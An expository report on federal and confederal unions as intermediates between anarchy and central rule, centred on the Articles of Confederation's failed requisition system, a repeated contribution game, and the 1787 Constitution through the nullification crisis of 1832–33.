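# Federal and confederal constitutions as intermediates between anarchy and central rule

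## Anarchy, central rule and the unions in between

A federal or confederal constitution joins several states in a lasting union with common institutions, while each state keeps its own government. People have usually turned to such unions to enforce the common limits that rival states often need, such as limits on arms and tariffs or minimum payments towards a shared defence. Every state gains if all of them comply, but each gains a little more by breaking the limit while the others keep to it. The states can trust one another, but this works only until one of them cheats. They can instead appoint an enforcer, but it is of little use unless it is stronger than any of them, and that strength may allow it to rule them.

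Philosophers who wrote about peace in Europe disagreed over how much power a union should have over its member states. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s article *Federalism*, Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought a European confederation would need every major power inside it, binding joint legislation, a ban on secession and common forces stronger than any single state. Immanuel Kant wanted a federation of free states with no power to coerce them.

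The delegates who drafted the United States Constitution ran into the same difficulty on 17 August 1787. They were debating a clause that would let the national legislature subdue a rebellion inside a state if that state's legislature asked for help. Charles Pinckney moved to remove the requirement that the state ask. Luther Martin objected, according to Teaching American History's *Friday August 17 Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, that a state ought to consent before any outside force entered it. In *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, Gouverneur Morris complains that the delegates "first form a strong man to protect us" and then want to tie his hands. The delegates amended the clause to cover cases where the state's legislature could not meet, but the amended clause failed on a tied vote of four states to four.

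### One tax under four arrangements

Suppose ten neighbouring states want a fleet to protect their shipping and agree that a one per cent tax on imports should pay for it.

Under *anarchy*, a system of states with no authority above them, the ten sign a treaty. (Anarchy does not mean disorder, and states under it make agreements all the time and often keep them.) Each government collects the tax at its own ports and hands over the money. If one stops paying, the others can protest, retaliate or stop paying too. In a speech that the Quill Project reproduces, James Madison told the Convention that under the law of nations, one party's breach of one article frees all the others to treat the whole treaty as dissolved, unless they would rather compel the offender to repair the breach.

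Under *central rule*, one authority can command all others, and they cannot check it. Its officials collect the tax in all ten territories, and no territory can hold back its share for long. They can also collect five per cent next year and spend it on something other than ships. A democratic unitary state falls short of full central rule because voters and courts restrain the government, but its regions usually keep their powers only as long as the national legislature allows.

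In a *confederation*, the union's decisions bind the member governments, which must then carry them out. To fund a shared fleet, for example, the common assembly sends each member government a requisition, a demand for its share of the cost. Each government decides how to raise the money, and if it raises none, the assembly can pursue only that government, not its taxpayers. Members can often veto decisions and may legally leave, and the centre (the union's common institutions) typically has no tax base of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many scholars would class the American states of 1776–1787, Switzerland from 1291 to 1847 and today's European Union as confederations, though the European Union has several federal traits.

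In a *federation* the centre makes laws for individuals and enforces them directly, while the members keep powers that the centre cannot remove alone. If a federation of ten members charges a one per cent import duty, a federal customs officer collects it from the importer, and an importer who refuses to pay goes before a judge. The member governments take no part in collecting the duty. They run their own schools and levy their own taxes under a constitution that neither they nor the centre can change alone.

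These are ideal types, and real unions mix them. In *Beyond anarchy*, McConaughey, Musgrave and Nexon (2018) classify political orders by how much autonomy the central authorities have, whether the centre or the members hold the balance of authority, and whether the centre has the same bargain with every member. They identify eight forms, including nation-states, empires and several kinds of federation and confederation, and expect to find elements of these forms within, across and among sovereign states. The political theorist Daniel Deudney uses the word negarchy for an order that rests on mutual restraint and is neither anarchy nor hierarchy.

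The definition depends on whether the centre can take away a member's powers on its own decision, so revenue shares are a misleading guide to where a union lies between anarchy and central rule. *Designing Federalism* (Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova, 2004) reproduces International Monetary Fund figures for the share of all government revenue taken in by governments below the national level. In 1997 this share was 41.7 per cent in the United States and 40.7 per cent in Russia, although the members of the two federations were far from equally secure. In Yugoslavia in 1990, shortly before it broke up, the share was 78.1 per cent.

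### Two dilemmas and the trade-off between them

De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in a draft called *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, describe two problems that every federal system must solve to survive. It must stop the centre from overwhelming the members, and it must stop the members from undermining the union by free-riding, that is, by enjoying a common good without contributing to it. The solutions must also be self-enforcing. No authority above the union can make officials keep the rules, so officials at each level must find it in their own interest to do so.

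Free riding by members and abuse of power by the centre are hard to prevent together because preventing the first makes the second more likely. In the fleet example, every member benefits from safe seas whether or not it paid, so each is tempted to hold back, especially when the others cannot easily see who paid what. An obvious remedy is a centre that audits members and fines defaulters. To deter cheating, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the contribution a member saves. If auditors catch only one cheat in four, the fine must be more than four times the contribution. The centre must be strong enough to collect this from an unwilling government, which also makes it strong enough to collect fines nobody owes.

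Defence makes the conflict sharper. De Figueiredo and Weingast give the example of a power to call up the members' militias, which makes the common defence more effective for the same money but also makes it easier to punish a member that wants to secede. Once leaving becomes harder, the threat to leave loses its value in bargaining, and the centre can keep more of the gains from union. In their model, a repeated game of contributions, the members therefore give the centre less power than they could. They stop at the point where a little more power would lose them as much in bargaining strength as they would gain from better common services.

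A centre can also be too weak. Members who fear encroachment (the centre's taking of powers that the constitution leaves to them) may deny it taxes, troops and inspectors, which protects them from the centre but leaves it unable to stop them from cheating one another. In *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007) describe the same dilemma in two actual federations, where too strong a centre risks overawing the members and too weak a one risks so much free-riding that the system falls apart.

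Madison and Alexander Hamilton denied that a constitution can adjust only the amount of central power, which would make this trade-off almost inescapable. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of their essays, they wanted to meet the fear of centralization through rules about who sits in the central authority and who chooses them, without reducing its powers over matters such as defence. The journal version of the model, de Figueiredo's *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (2005), contains another way to loosen the trade-off. A written constitution can mark the limits of the centre's power, so that the members recognize an encroachment and resist it together. But written limits are not enough on their own, and Filippov and colleagues call constitutional clauses "parchment barriers" when no politician has a reason of his own to uphold them. The theory of safeguards, the devices that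 punish or prevent breaches by the centre or the members, deals with which institutions supply such reasons.

### Hamilton's case for law on persons

In December 1787 New York newspapers were printing essays in favour of the proposed Constitution by Hamilton, Madison and John Jay, who shared the name Publius. In *The Federalist 15*, Hamilton criticised the existing confederation, whose Congress could demand men and money from the states but could not raise either directly from citizens. He wrote that its "great and radical vice" was making laws for governments instead of individuals.

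The argument begins with the premise that a command without a penalty is only advice. Penalties can be enforced by courts or by arms. Courts act on individuals, for example by fining a merchant or having his goods seized, but in the last resort only soldiers can enforce a judgment against a government. So if a union's laws apply only to governments, any breach could lead to war.

Publius thought breaches were certain, because each member of an assembly feels less shame than someone acting alone and because rulers dislike outside control. Each member government would judge common measures by its local interest, with little knowledge of the whole, and all thirteen would have to agree before anything happened. Default also spread, because when some states paid less than others, the better payers asked why they should carry more than their share, and one after another they withdrew their support.

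In *The Federalist 16*, published three days later, Hamilton argued that force was a poor remedy for this. A centre without a large army must rely on soldiers from the obedient members, so enforcement becomes a war between two groups of members, which the stronger group wins whether or not it has the law on its side. Defaulters in the same position would band together, a large state would persuade some of its neighbours to join it, and foreign powers would gladly help. The first such war would probably end the union. Hamilton called this its violent death, but thought it more likely that the union would end quietly, with the states that had paid refusing to march against the others and ceasing to pay as well. Even a determined centre would seldom know when to act, because a state unwilling to pay can always claim that it is unable to, and the majority of the day would decide whether to believe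 it. A permanent army big enough to overawe the largest states would bring military despotism, and Hamilton doubted that the union could ever afford such an army.

If force against governments either destroys the union or never happens, the central government has to deal with citizens directly, through the same courts and magistrates that the states use. Hamilton considered the objection that a hostile state could also obstruct federal laws on individuals, which would still lead to violence. He answered that this would take active resistance, whereas a state can defeat a requisition simply by not complying. Its legislature can quietly do nothing and offer excuses. A federal tax on individuals goes ahead unless the state intervenes openly, in a way that everyone can recognize as a breach. To succeed, the state would need the support of its own judges and people.

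Hamilton wrote this argument to win a ratification fight, and its last step depends on a guess about how judges and citizens would behave. He admitted that no form of government could prevent the great upheavals that tear countries apart. American history bears this out, since it took a civil war, as Filippov and colleagues observe, to settle that federal law stands above state law. Applying federal law directly to citizens made defiance more visible and riskier, but it did not remove the chance of war. The claim that courts are useless against governments is also open to question. Its hardest test is the European Union, whose court rules against member states without an army to enforce its decisions.

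Hamilton also wrote in his essay that confederacies had rarely tried force "but against the weaker members", and that most attempts had set one half of the union fighting the other. A week later, in *The Federalist 20* (1787), Madison and Hamilton gave the example of the United Provinces of the Netherlands, where each of the seven provinces owed a quota. In practice, the willing provinces covered the missing shares at once and recovered the money afterwards as best they could. Holland was rich enough to advance the money and influential enough to get it back, and more than once it was collected at bayonet point. Madison and Hamilton thought this possible, though dreadful, where one member outweighs all the rest and several are too small to resist, but utterly impracticable where several members could each defend themselves.

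If they were right, a centre that can coerce only governments will either use force on small members and leave large ones alone, or split the union. A centre that subdued a strong member and kept the union whole would count against the prediction. Strong members that obeyed for decades with no threat of force would show that something other than force can hold a union together, though they would not refute the prediction. Armies fought against member states in Switzerland in 1847 and in the German Confederation in 1866.

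### Two ways to fail

A federal or confederal union can fail by dissolving into anarchy or by turning into central rule. It dissolves if members leave or stop obeying until the centre has nothing left to govern, and it centralizes if the centre takes over the members' powers until they can exercise them only with its permission.

A weak union can end in either anarchy or central rule, according to Madison and Hamilton. The Dutch States General, the assembly of the provinces, needed unanimity for important decisions but could not always wait for it. In 1648 it concluded the peace of Westphalia without Zeeland's consent, and in 1688 its members signed a treaty on their own authority, risking execution. Madison and Hamilton suggested that tyranny may have grown more often out of powers seized in an emergency under a defective constitution than out of ample powers lawfully held. The Dutch examples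 support this claim only weakly, since neither treaty produced a tyrant, but they do show that a centre can override its members even when they have kept it weak.

A federation's centre can grow without the federation failing. Filippov and colleagues report that in the United States national revenue was 0.6 times state and local revenue in 1902 and roughly equal to it a century later, yet they still class the country as stable. They call a federation stable if it changes fairly peacefully and under rules set beforehand. That test is sensible, but for the purposes of this report the members must also still hold something that the centre cannot take from them by acting alone.

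The most useful cases to study are those where the design or the outcome varies sharply. The American states lived under a confederation and then a federation within a few years, with the same members and many of the same politicians, which makes this close to a controlled comparison. Switzerland made the same change in 1848 and has remained a federation since. The German Confederation ended in a war among its members. The European Union enforces a large body of law with almost no coercive force of its own. Yugoslavia fell apart, while Russia held together but reduced its regions' autonomy. A ruling party had already governed both from the centre, whereas the American and Swiss unions grew out of existing governments. These few selected cases can show how a particular design worked or failed, but they cannot be used to estimate the odds that a new union will last, and they leave out unions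 that rivals discussed but never formed.

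## The Articles of Confederation, 1781–1789

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, required the thirteen states to pay for a common government but gave it no way to make them pay. Congress approved the Articles in November 1777, during the war with Britain. Maryland, the last state to ratify, signed on 1 March 1781, and Congress met under the new rules the next day.

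### How the Confederation worked

The *United States Senate Manual, 104th Congress* reprints the Articles in full. Congress was a single assembly, and the only executive was the committees and officers it appointed. Each state sent two to seven delegates, paid their expenses, could recall them at any time, and had one vote regardless of population. Ordinary questions needed the votes of seven states. Nine had to agree before Congress could go to war, make a treaty, borrow or spend money, or fix the size of the army. Amendments to the Articles needed the approval of Congress and of every state legislature.

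An absent state had the same effect as a state voting no, and delegates were often absent. When the treaty that ended the war reached Congress in November 1783, weeks passed before the nine states needed to ratify it were present. According to the Library of Congress' *To Form a More Perfect Union*, some members considered meeting in a sick delegate's room so that they could count him as present.

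Congress raised money by requisition. It set a total and divided it among the states by the value of their land and buildings, and each legislature chose the taxes to raise its quota. Nobody had reliable land values, and *The Distribution of Congressional Spending During the American Revolution, 1775-1780* (Grubb, 2008) found that the wartime quotas followed population instead. Congress also requisitioned troops in proportion to each state's white inhabitants. These requisitions were "binding" under Article IX, and in Article XIII every state promised to abide by the decisions of Congress.

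The Articles contained no penalty for a state that broke this promise. They did limit arms. In peacetime, no state could keep more warships or troops, beyond its militia, than Congress thought it needed. The Articles also set a procedure for disputes between states. If the two sides could not agree on judges, Congress named three people from each state, the parties struck names in turn until thirteen were left, and Congress drew seven to nine of those by lot. The judgment was final, but the Articles required Congress only to file it among its acts.

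### What the states paid

The figures for the war years disagree. The magazine Financial History (2017) puts compliance with the quotas at roughly 50 per cent in 1781 and 1782. An undated Treasury account on DocSouth, a University of North Carolina archive, covers an $8 million requisition, probably that of October 1781, and lists payments of about $422,000, or 5 per cent. The account leaves out provisions that South Carolina and Georgia had supplied to the southern army, and states may have paid more later, so it understates their total contributions, but it is the better measure of the cash the Treasury had received. Rhode Island had paid 17 per cent of its quota, the largest share of any state, while Virginia had paid less than 3 per cent and Delaware and the three southernmost states had paid nothing.

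A Treasury circular on DocSouth puts Congress's requisitions on the states since September 1782 at $11.98 million, of which $8.52 million was unpaid at the end of June 1786. The unpaid share is misleadingly high because the total includes a requisition made only that August. Without it, the states had paid about 42 per cent of $8.2 million. More than a fifth of what they paid was in indents, certificates for interest on the public debt that states could hand over in place of coin.

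Congress lacked coin. In a DocSouth document from early 1786, a committee reported that tax receipts averaged about $675,000 a year from November 1781 to November 1784, then fell to a yearly rate of $371,000 over the next fourteen months. The committee considered this too little to run even the cheapest peacetime government, before any payment on the foreign debt.

The states also paid their requisitions in ways that left Congress poorer. Financial History (2015) recounts that when Congress stopped paying interest to its domestic creditors in 1782, Pennsylvania gave the creditors living there state certificates instead, accepted the certificates as tax payments and credited them against its requisition. This relieved Congress of some interest but brought it no hard money. Several states followed, and by 1786 they had taken over much of the national debt, so many public creditors looked to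 their state for payment.

In 1785 Congress asked the states for $3 million, four times the previous year's levy, according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*. The legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the request. According to Johnson's *The Rise of the Righteous Anger* (2005), New Jersey refused because its people already paid import duties on goods that came through New York or Philadelphia. In August 1786 Congress requested $3,777,062, due on 1 January 1787. Financial History says that the states paid 2 per cent of it, while Johnson says that Congress collected $663, less than a fiftieth of one per cent. The two may have counted at different dates, but on either figure the requisition system had stopped working.

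### Five years of failed amendments

Some politicians wanted to collect the states' quotas by force. In October 1780 New York's assembly proposed that Congress send the army into any state that fell short and make it supply its quota (Ruppert, *Coercive Powers Amendment*, 2015). The following March a committee that included James Madison drafted an amendment allowing Congress to use land and sea forces against delinquent states and to seize their ships and goods. Madison thought that two or three armed vessels placed against a state's trade would be enough. The committee reported on 16 March 1781, fifteen days after the Articles took effect. According to *Committee Report on Carrying the Confederation into Effect* (2024), a commentary from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, this report began the campaign to strengthen Congress. A larger committee, with a member from each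 state, reduced the plan to temporary wartime embargoes and a rule that taxes voted for Congress should go straight to its receivers, but this version never won enough votes either.

Others wanted to give Congress an income of its own. In February 1781 Congress asked the states for power to levy a 5 per cent duty on imports. By the autumn of 1782 every state except Rhode Island had agreed. In December Madison, Alexander Hamilton and Thomas FitzSimons wrote an appeal to Rhode Island, but it failed. Virginia then withdrew its consent, which ended the plan that month.

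The 1783 version contained many concessions, as shown by the text in CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties*. The duties would last at most twenty-five years and pay only war debts. States would appoint the collectors, though only Congress could dismiss them. The states would also raise a combined $1.5 million a year from taxes of their own choosing. The plan would take effect only after all thirteen states had accepted every part of it, and after that no state could withdraw alone. By early 1786, seven states had granted the duty in a usable form, two had granted it on conditions and four had not granted it. *The Fathers of the Constitution* reports that after another appeal every state except New York agreed, which was enough to defeat the plan. New York had a busy port, and New Jersey's complaint suggests why New York might have wanted to keep the customs revenue.

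Congress also failed to gain power over commerce when it sent the states an amendment in 1785 and few replied. James Monroe, who chaired the committee that proposed it, concluded that the states were afraid to grant the power because it was so important.

The most inventive plan for reform came on 7 August 1786, when a grand committee proposed seven amendments. CSAC's *Amendments to the Articles of Confederation Proposed by a Grand Committee* (2024) gives the text. Congress would regulate trade with the assent of nine states. New revenue systems lasting up to fifteen years would need approval from eleven state legislatures instead of thirteen. Seven federal judges would hear appeals from state courts on treaties, trade and federal revenue.

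The committee's answer to unpaid requisitions worked by stages:

- A state that was late in passing the necessary laws would owe an extra 10 per cent a year on its quota. For missing troops it would owe their average cost plus 12 per cent a year.
- If it had still not complied after ten months, and a majority of the states had, Congress could collect the money from that state's taxpayers, using the state's own last tax law, assessors and collectors.
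- If the state's legislature obstructed this, Congress could appoint its own collectors and sheriffs.
- If the state or its citizens resisted even then, and the state did not disown the resistance, it would be in open violation of the federal compact.

This was a cautious step towards laws that act directly on individuals. Congress would have dealt with citizens only where their state government had defaulted, and only when most of the other states had complied, so no state risked being forced to pay for a union that the rest had abandoned. The last stage was weak, because the committee attached no consequence to an open violation. The whole package also needed the approval of all thirteen legislatures, the requirement that had stopped the import duties. Congress set 14 August for the debate, but there is no record that it ever took place. By then northern and southern members were quarrelling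 over a proposed treaty with Spain, which blocked the amendments.

### Shays' Rebellion

In the autumn of 1786, indebted farmers in western Massachusetts, led by Daniel Shays and others, closed the courts to stop suits for debts and taxes. In January 1787 they marched on the federal arsenal at Springfield. Congress tried to raise troops but largely failed, and Massachusetts put down the uprising with a privately funded army.

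In *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, Cain and Dougherty (1999) use the episode to examine whether the states left requisitions unpaid because they were too poor or because they had reasons to hold back. They conclude that the states had enough resources to fund a national army but withheld them. They attribute this to free-riding, which they expect in any system of voluntary requisitions.

A legislature that defaulted on a requisition may have been cheating the other states, sparing its own farmers, or both. Coin was scarce in the countryside, so a state could have the means to pay overall and still be unable to collect coin from the people it taxed. In New Hampshire, some town meetings voted to refuse because they could not pay. The Tax Policy Center's *Taxation and the Origins of the Constitution* reports that 40 per cent of the 1785 requisition was meant for domestic bondholders, while only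 2 per cent of Americans held government bonds.

### Madison's diagnosis

In April 1787, a month before the Philadelphia convention, Madison's *Vices of the Political System of the United States* listed twelve faults. The first was the states' failure to meet requisitions, which he thought followed so naturally from their number and independence that the existing system could not cure it. The second was state encroachment on federal authority. Georgia had made its own wars and treaties with Indian nations, pairs of states had signed compacts without Congress's permission, and Massachusetts had raised troops that it meant to keep, despite the Articles' limit on state forces.

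He explains this under the seventh heading, the want of sanction and coercion. He argued that a law without a sanction is not a law, so the Articles were in fact a treaty between sovereign states, and that their framers had trusted too much in the good faith and good sense of thirteen legislatures. He gave three reasons why that trust was bound to fail. Any common measure bears harder on some members than on others. Politicians seeking popularity will exaggerate the unfairness, or see it where there is none. And each state's doubt about the others "may prevent the compliance of any", even if all would privately like to comply.

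Distrust is a separate cause of default from free-riding, because a distrustful state expects the others not to pay, while a free-rider relies on their paying. A penalty can deal with both, but reliable news of who has paid might also overcome distrust. *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* (Dougherty 2009) quotes Edmund Randolph of Virginia, who complained that every state used the likely delinquency of the others as its pretext. *The History of State Compliance* (Dougherty 2000) quotes Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut, who described states that had paid at first and grown "equally remiss" when they found themselves carrying the whole burden. Hamilton gave the same account of how default had spread in *The Federalist 15*, published in December 1787.

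Madison added under his eighth heading that in several states only the legislature had approved the Articles. If a state law conflicted with an act of Congress, state judges would decide which prevailed, and he expected them to favour their own state.

### A game of contributions

A small model helps show when a requisition system without penalties can work. In *Marginal cost sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, Dougherty and Cain (1997) used a simple public-goods analysis to argue that rational states would not share costs as the Articles intended. The model here adds repetition, because the states faced the same choice every year.

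Suppose that each year, each of N states pays either 1 or nothing. Every unit paid produces common goods worth b, which the N states share equally, so a state gets back b/N from its own payment. If b is greater than 1 but b/N is less than 1, each payment benefits the union as a whole but leaves the state that made it worse off.

With thirteen states and b = 3, each state gains 2 in a year if all pay. A state that defaults while the other twelve pay gains 36/13, or about 2.77. In a single year, each state does better by defaulting whatever the others do, so all thirteen default and gain nothing.

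Now let the years repeat, and suppose that every state pays as long as all have paid so far, but none ever pays again after the first default. Write δ for the weight a state gives to next year's gains compared with this year's, somewhere between 0 and 1. Paying for ever is worth

(b − 1) + δ(b − 1) + δ²(b − 1) + … = (b − 1)/(1 − δ).

Defaulting brings b(N − 1)/N once and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good when

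(b − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ b(N − 1)/N,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (N − b)/(b(N − 1)).

If b = 3 in wartime, when a common army is worth a great deal, thirteen states need a δ of only 10/36, or about 0.28. If b = 1.2 in peacetime, they need 11.8/14.4, or about 0.82. Both values of b are illustrative. The number of states matters much less than b. At b = 1.2, the threshold is 0.79 for five states and 0.83 for fifty.

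The weight a state puts on the future, δ, includes the chance that the union will survive another year. If a state sees a one-in-five risk of dissolution each year, its δ is at most 0.8, so in the peacetime case it stops paying, which makes dissolution more likely. The fall in receipts after 1784 is consistent with this, though the slump and the shortage of coin would also have reduced receipts.

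The model leaves out several things that mattered:

- **Uneven benefits.** Grubb shows that Congress spent most of its money where the fighting was, so for years the southern states got back far less than their quotas asked of them. A state in that position has a lower b than its neighbours.
- **Forgiveness.** The threat to stop for ever is not very believable. If one state defaults, the other twelve are still better off paying than letting everything collapse (by 1.77 each when b = 3, by 0.11 when b = 1.2). The real states carried defaulters for years.
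- **Distrust.** If every state expects the others to default, defaulting is the best reply at any value of δ. The formula gives the condition under which cooperation can last, and cannot guarantee that it will start.
- **Poor information.** The model assumes that everyone sees who paid. In reality states paid late, in part, in paper or in flour. Bendor and Mookherjee (1987), in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action*, study repeated games in which members cannot observe each other's contributions perfectly, which makes cooperation harder to sustain.
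- **Exit and central power.** No state in the model can leave, and leaving has no cost. Nor is there a centre that can punish, which the 2005 version of *Self-Enforcing Federalism* adds to a repeated game of this kind.

### Why the states paid anything

State payments did not fall to zero, at least until 1786, although the model predicts that they do once states start defaulting. One explanation is that paying brought a state direct benefits, such as an army between it and the British or interest for its own bondholders.

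In *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009), Keith Dougherty used the record of troop requisitions to test two rival claims from the ratification debate. Federalists had held that state politicians acted alone and contributed when the Continental army protected their own state. Anti-Federalists, who opposed the new Constitution, had held that state politicians knew their duty to the union and contributed to meet its needs, wherever the danger was. Dougherty found, with some qualification, that contributions fitted the Federalist account better.

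The test covers a war, when the common danger was greatest and states should have felt their duty most strongly. If local interest explains contributions even then, states were unlikely to fill the treasury out of duty in 1786. The result concerns soldiers, though, and may not apply to money. A threatened state had an obvious use for nearby troops but not for interest payments to Amsterdam.

### Was low compliance a useful check?

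Some economists think that the Articles worked as they should. In *The Articles of Confederation Show the Need for Direct Taxation?*, Beaulier, Hall and VanMetre (2009) accept that Congress had trouble raising money but count this as a benefit, because a centre that must ask its members for every dollar cannot grow into an all-powerful state. Russell Sobel had earlier gone further and denied that the states faced a collective action problem at all. In *Defending the Articles of Confederation*, Dougherty (2001) replied that the question depends on evidence about whether the states got less of the common goods than they would have wanted.

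In 1786 a committee reported that defence against the Barbary powers' attacks on American shipping, protection of the frontier and the building of military magazines all depended on requisitions. It saw no hope of paying for these and the foreign debt as well. The committee was pleading for money and had reason to exaggerate, but the receipts it cited came from the Treasury's books.

A stronger reply to the dissenters is that the states already had tight control over the size of the budget, since Congress could spend nothing without the consent of nine states and any legislature could recall its delegates at will. Default let a state that had approved the spending, or lost the vote fairly, leave the bill to the states that paid, whether or not the programme was worth its cost. The dissenters are right that nobody had to fear oppression by this Congress, and the states clearly valued that,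 but a smaller budget that every state paid would have kept them just as safe.

The Confederation accomplished some things without the power to punish states that disobeyed. Its states finished the war and made peace. In December 1782 a court chosen under the Articles awarded the disputed Wyoming Valley to Pennsylvania. Connecticut's government accepted the ruling even though the court had no troops, but settlers from Connecticut went on fighting for their farms. State governments ignored most of what Congress asked of them in that decade, but this ruling was fairly easy for Connecticut to obey because it had never fully controlled the valley and still had other western land to bargain over. States with claims beyond the mountains ceded most of them to the union, and in July 1787 Congress passed the Northwest Ordinance to govern the territory north of the Ohio River. Congress could sell the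 ceded land to raise money without waiting for thirteen legislatures to vote a tax.

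## The United States Constitution from 1787 to today

In July 1787, while Congress was passing the Northwest Ordinance in New York, a convention in Philadelphia was drafting a constitution to replace the Articles of Confederation. Only twelve commissioners from five states had attended a meeting at Annapolis the previous September. They were too few to propose reforms, so they called for a larger convention in May. Every state except Rhode Island sent delegates.

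Earlier plans had focused on which extra powers to give Congress. The Virginia delegates, who arrived first and wrote a plan while they waited for the others, started instead with the structure of the government. Mittal, Rakove and Weingast (2010), in *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences*, stress that the delegates could easily have patched the Articles of Confederation and that many people would have praised their caution. Madison, who no longer believed that the states would comply voluntarily, pushed for a larger change.

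### What the changes of 1787 repaired

Congress could now tax people directly, with its own officers collecting import duties and excises, so it no longer depended on requisitions from the states. It passed a tariff in July 1789, and import duties supplied most federal revenue until the Civil War. Two bargains made this power easier for the states to accept. The southern states, which depended on crop exports, got a ban on export taxes, and the northern states got a rule that simple majorities could pass shipping laws.

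The new power faced its first violent test in 1794, when farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked the collectors of a federal tax on whiskey. President Washington called out nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states, including Pennsylvania, and the resistance collapsed before they arrived. The union was enforcing its law against individuals whom no state government supported, the situation Hamilton had hoped to create.

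With federal courts, the union no longer had to rely on thirteen sets of state judges. Under the Articles, states had obstructed British merchants trying to collect prewar debts, which the peace treaty protected. Virginia had let debtors clear such debts by paying depreciated paper money to the state. In 1796 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ware v. Hylton* that the treaty overrode Virginia's law and the merchants could still collect.

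The supremacy clause made the Constitution, federal laws passed under it and treaties the supreme law of the land, which judges in every state must follow even when state law conflicts. Madison had wanted to go further and let Congress veto state laws. According to Mittal and colleagues, he meant the veto both to defend federal policy and to protect minorities from their own state legislatures. The Convention rejected it. Under the clause, a state law that conflicts with federal law can stay in force until somebody sues, but Congress cannot strike down a state law merely because it dislikes it.

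The Articles had weak standing in state courts and could be amended only if every state agreed. Ratification by elected conventions dealt with both faults. The delegates sent the Constitution to a convention in each state and required the approval of only nine states, which broke the Articles' rule on amendment. The Federalists also limited each convention to a yes or no vote on the whole text. Mittal and colleagues credit this procedure with giving the new government unusual legitimacy, because Americans soon argued over what the Constitution's clauses meant but never over whether it was valid.

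The equal Senate was a concession to the small states, which had enjoyed an equal vote under the Articles and feared losing it. The Senate did fix a smaller fault of the Articles, because senators vote as individuals and an absent delegation no longer counts as a vote against. *The Philadelphian system* (Deudney, 1995) quotes Madison's view that the equal vote both recognized the states' remaining sovereignty and helped to preserve it. Mittal and colleagues, however, think the quarrel between large and small states was false, because a state's size is not an interest that needs protecting, and that slavery was the interest the delegates had to accommodate. The slave states won the right to count three-fifths of their slaves toward their share of seats in the House of Representatives.

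### Checks on the new centre

The Constitution lists the powers of Congress and leaves the rest to the states. In *The Federalist 45*, Madison called the federal powers "few and defined" and expected them to deal mainly with war, peace, diplomacy and foreign trade (Hoover Institution, 2024).

The Constitution's list of congressional powers proved open to broad interpretation. Three days before the Convention ended, Madison moved to let Congress charter corporations, and the delegates rejected the motion, eight states to three. He could reasonably conclude that Congress lacked the power. A few years later Hamilton, as Treasury Secretary, argued that Congress could charter a national bank under its power to make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its listed powers, and Washington agreed. A list of powers limits a central government only as far as its interpreters allow, and in this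 case the interpreters were members of that government.

The Constitution also checked federal power by dividing control of armed force. Congress could raise an army but could not fund it for more than two years at a time. It could call out the state militias only to execute federal law, suppress insurrection or repel invasion. The states appointed the militia's officers and trained the men. In *The Federalist 46* Madison estimated that the country could support a standing army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, who would face nearly half a million armed militiamen under officers chosen by the states. In practice the army was far smaller. The Mises Institute's *Breaking Away*, a book that argues for secession, reports that Congress at first opposed raising it much above 1,000 men. After Indian nations destroyed a federal force in 1791, Congress authorized about 5,000.

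### The union before 1861 as a negarchy

Students of international politics usually assume hierarchy inside states, where one authority monopolizes force, and anarchy between them. Deudney (1996) calls this the Westphalian model in *Binding sovereigns*. A year earlier, he had argued that the American union between 1787 and 1861 does not fit it. The union had no monopoly of legitimate violence, so it was not a full state, and its members had too little autonomy for it to be a system of states. He calls it the Philadelphian system and treats it as an example of negarchy, or order through mutual restraint.

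The clearest evidence is how Americans divided control of their weapons. The president commanded a small army that depended on Congress for money. Governors controlled the militias until the president called them out, and many citizens owned their own guns. To command all these forces, one person would have needed the cooperation of Congress, the governors and a large part of the public. In the War of 1812, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to hand over their militias, saying that none of the three constitutional purposes for calling them out applied. The Supreme Court ruled in *Martin v. Mott* (1827) that the president alone judges whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia, but a president still had to get the men to march.

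The union also had to absorb new territory without letting the original states rule it as a colony. The land ordinance of 1784, a forerunner of the Northwest Ordinance, promised that new states would join on essentially equal terms with the old ones. Each admission became a contest for power because every new state brought two senators, so Congress tended to admit slave and free states in pairs, such as Maine and Missouri in 1820 and 1821, and Arkansas and Michigan in 1836 and 1837. Deudney points to similarities between the compromises of this period and European treaties, though American politicians balanced power with Senate seats rather than armies and alliances.

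### Nullification, 1832–33

South Carolina tested whether a member state could cancel a federal law within its borders. The state's planters sold cotton abroad and bought manufactured goods, so tariffs that protected northern industry raised their costs. Congress passed a very high tariff in 1828 and only partly lowered it in 1832.

John C. Calhoun, the vice-president, argued that the Constitution was a compact among the peoples of the separate states, each of which remained sovereign and could judge for itself whether the centre had exceeded its powers. In his view, a state that found a breach could suspend the law within its borders unless three-quarters of the states amended the Constitution to grant the disputed power. Senator Daniel Webster replied for the nationalists that a national democratic majority was sovereign. Deudney places the design of 1787 between these positions. Its many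 vetoes protect minorities, but no single state holds a veto.

On 24 November 1832 a convention in South Carolina declared the federal tariffs of 1828 and 1832 void in the state from 1 February 1833. It barred appeals on the matter to the United States Supreme Court and threatened secession if the federal government used force. The legislature then passed laws to help importers recover goods that customs officers had seized, and the governor began to enlist volunteers. In December President Andrew Jackson proclaimed that disunion by armed force was treason, and he reinforced the harbour forts at Charleston.

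Congress passed two laws, and Jackson signed both on 2 March 1833. The Force Bill let him use the army, navy and militia, and it let customs collectors work in a hostile state without help from any state official. Importers normally paid duties on credit by signing a bond, which they could refuse to honour in the hope that a friendly local jury would support them. The bill let collectors demand cash before releasing the goods and move the customs house to a fort or a ship. It also let defendants move cases from state to federal courts. The second law, a compromise that Henry Clay and Calhoun had worked out, cut every duty above 20 per cent in stages until 1842.

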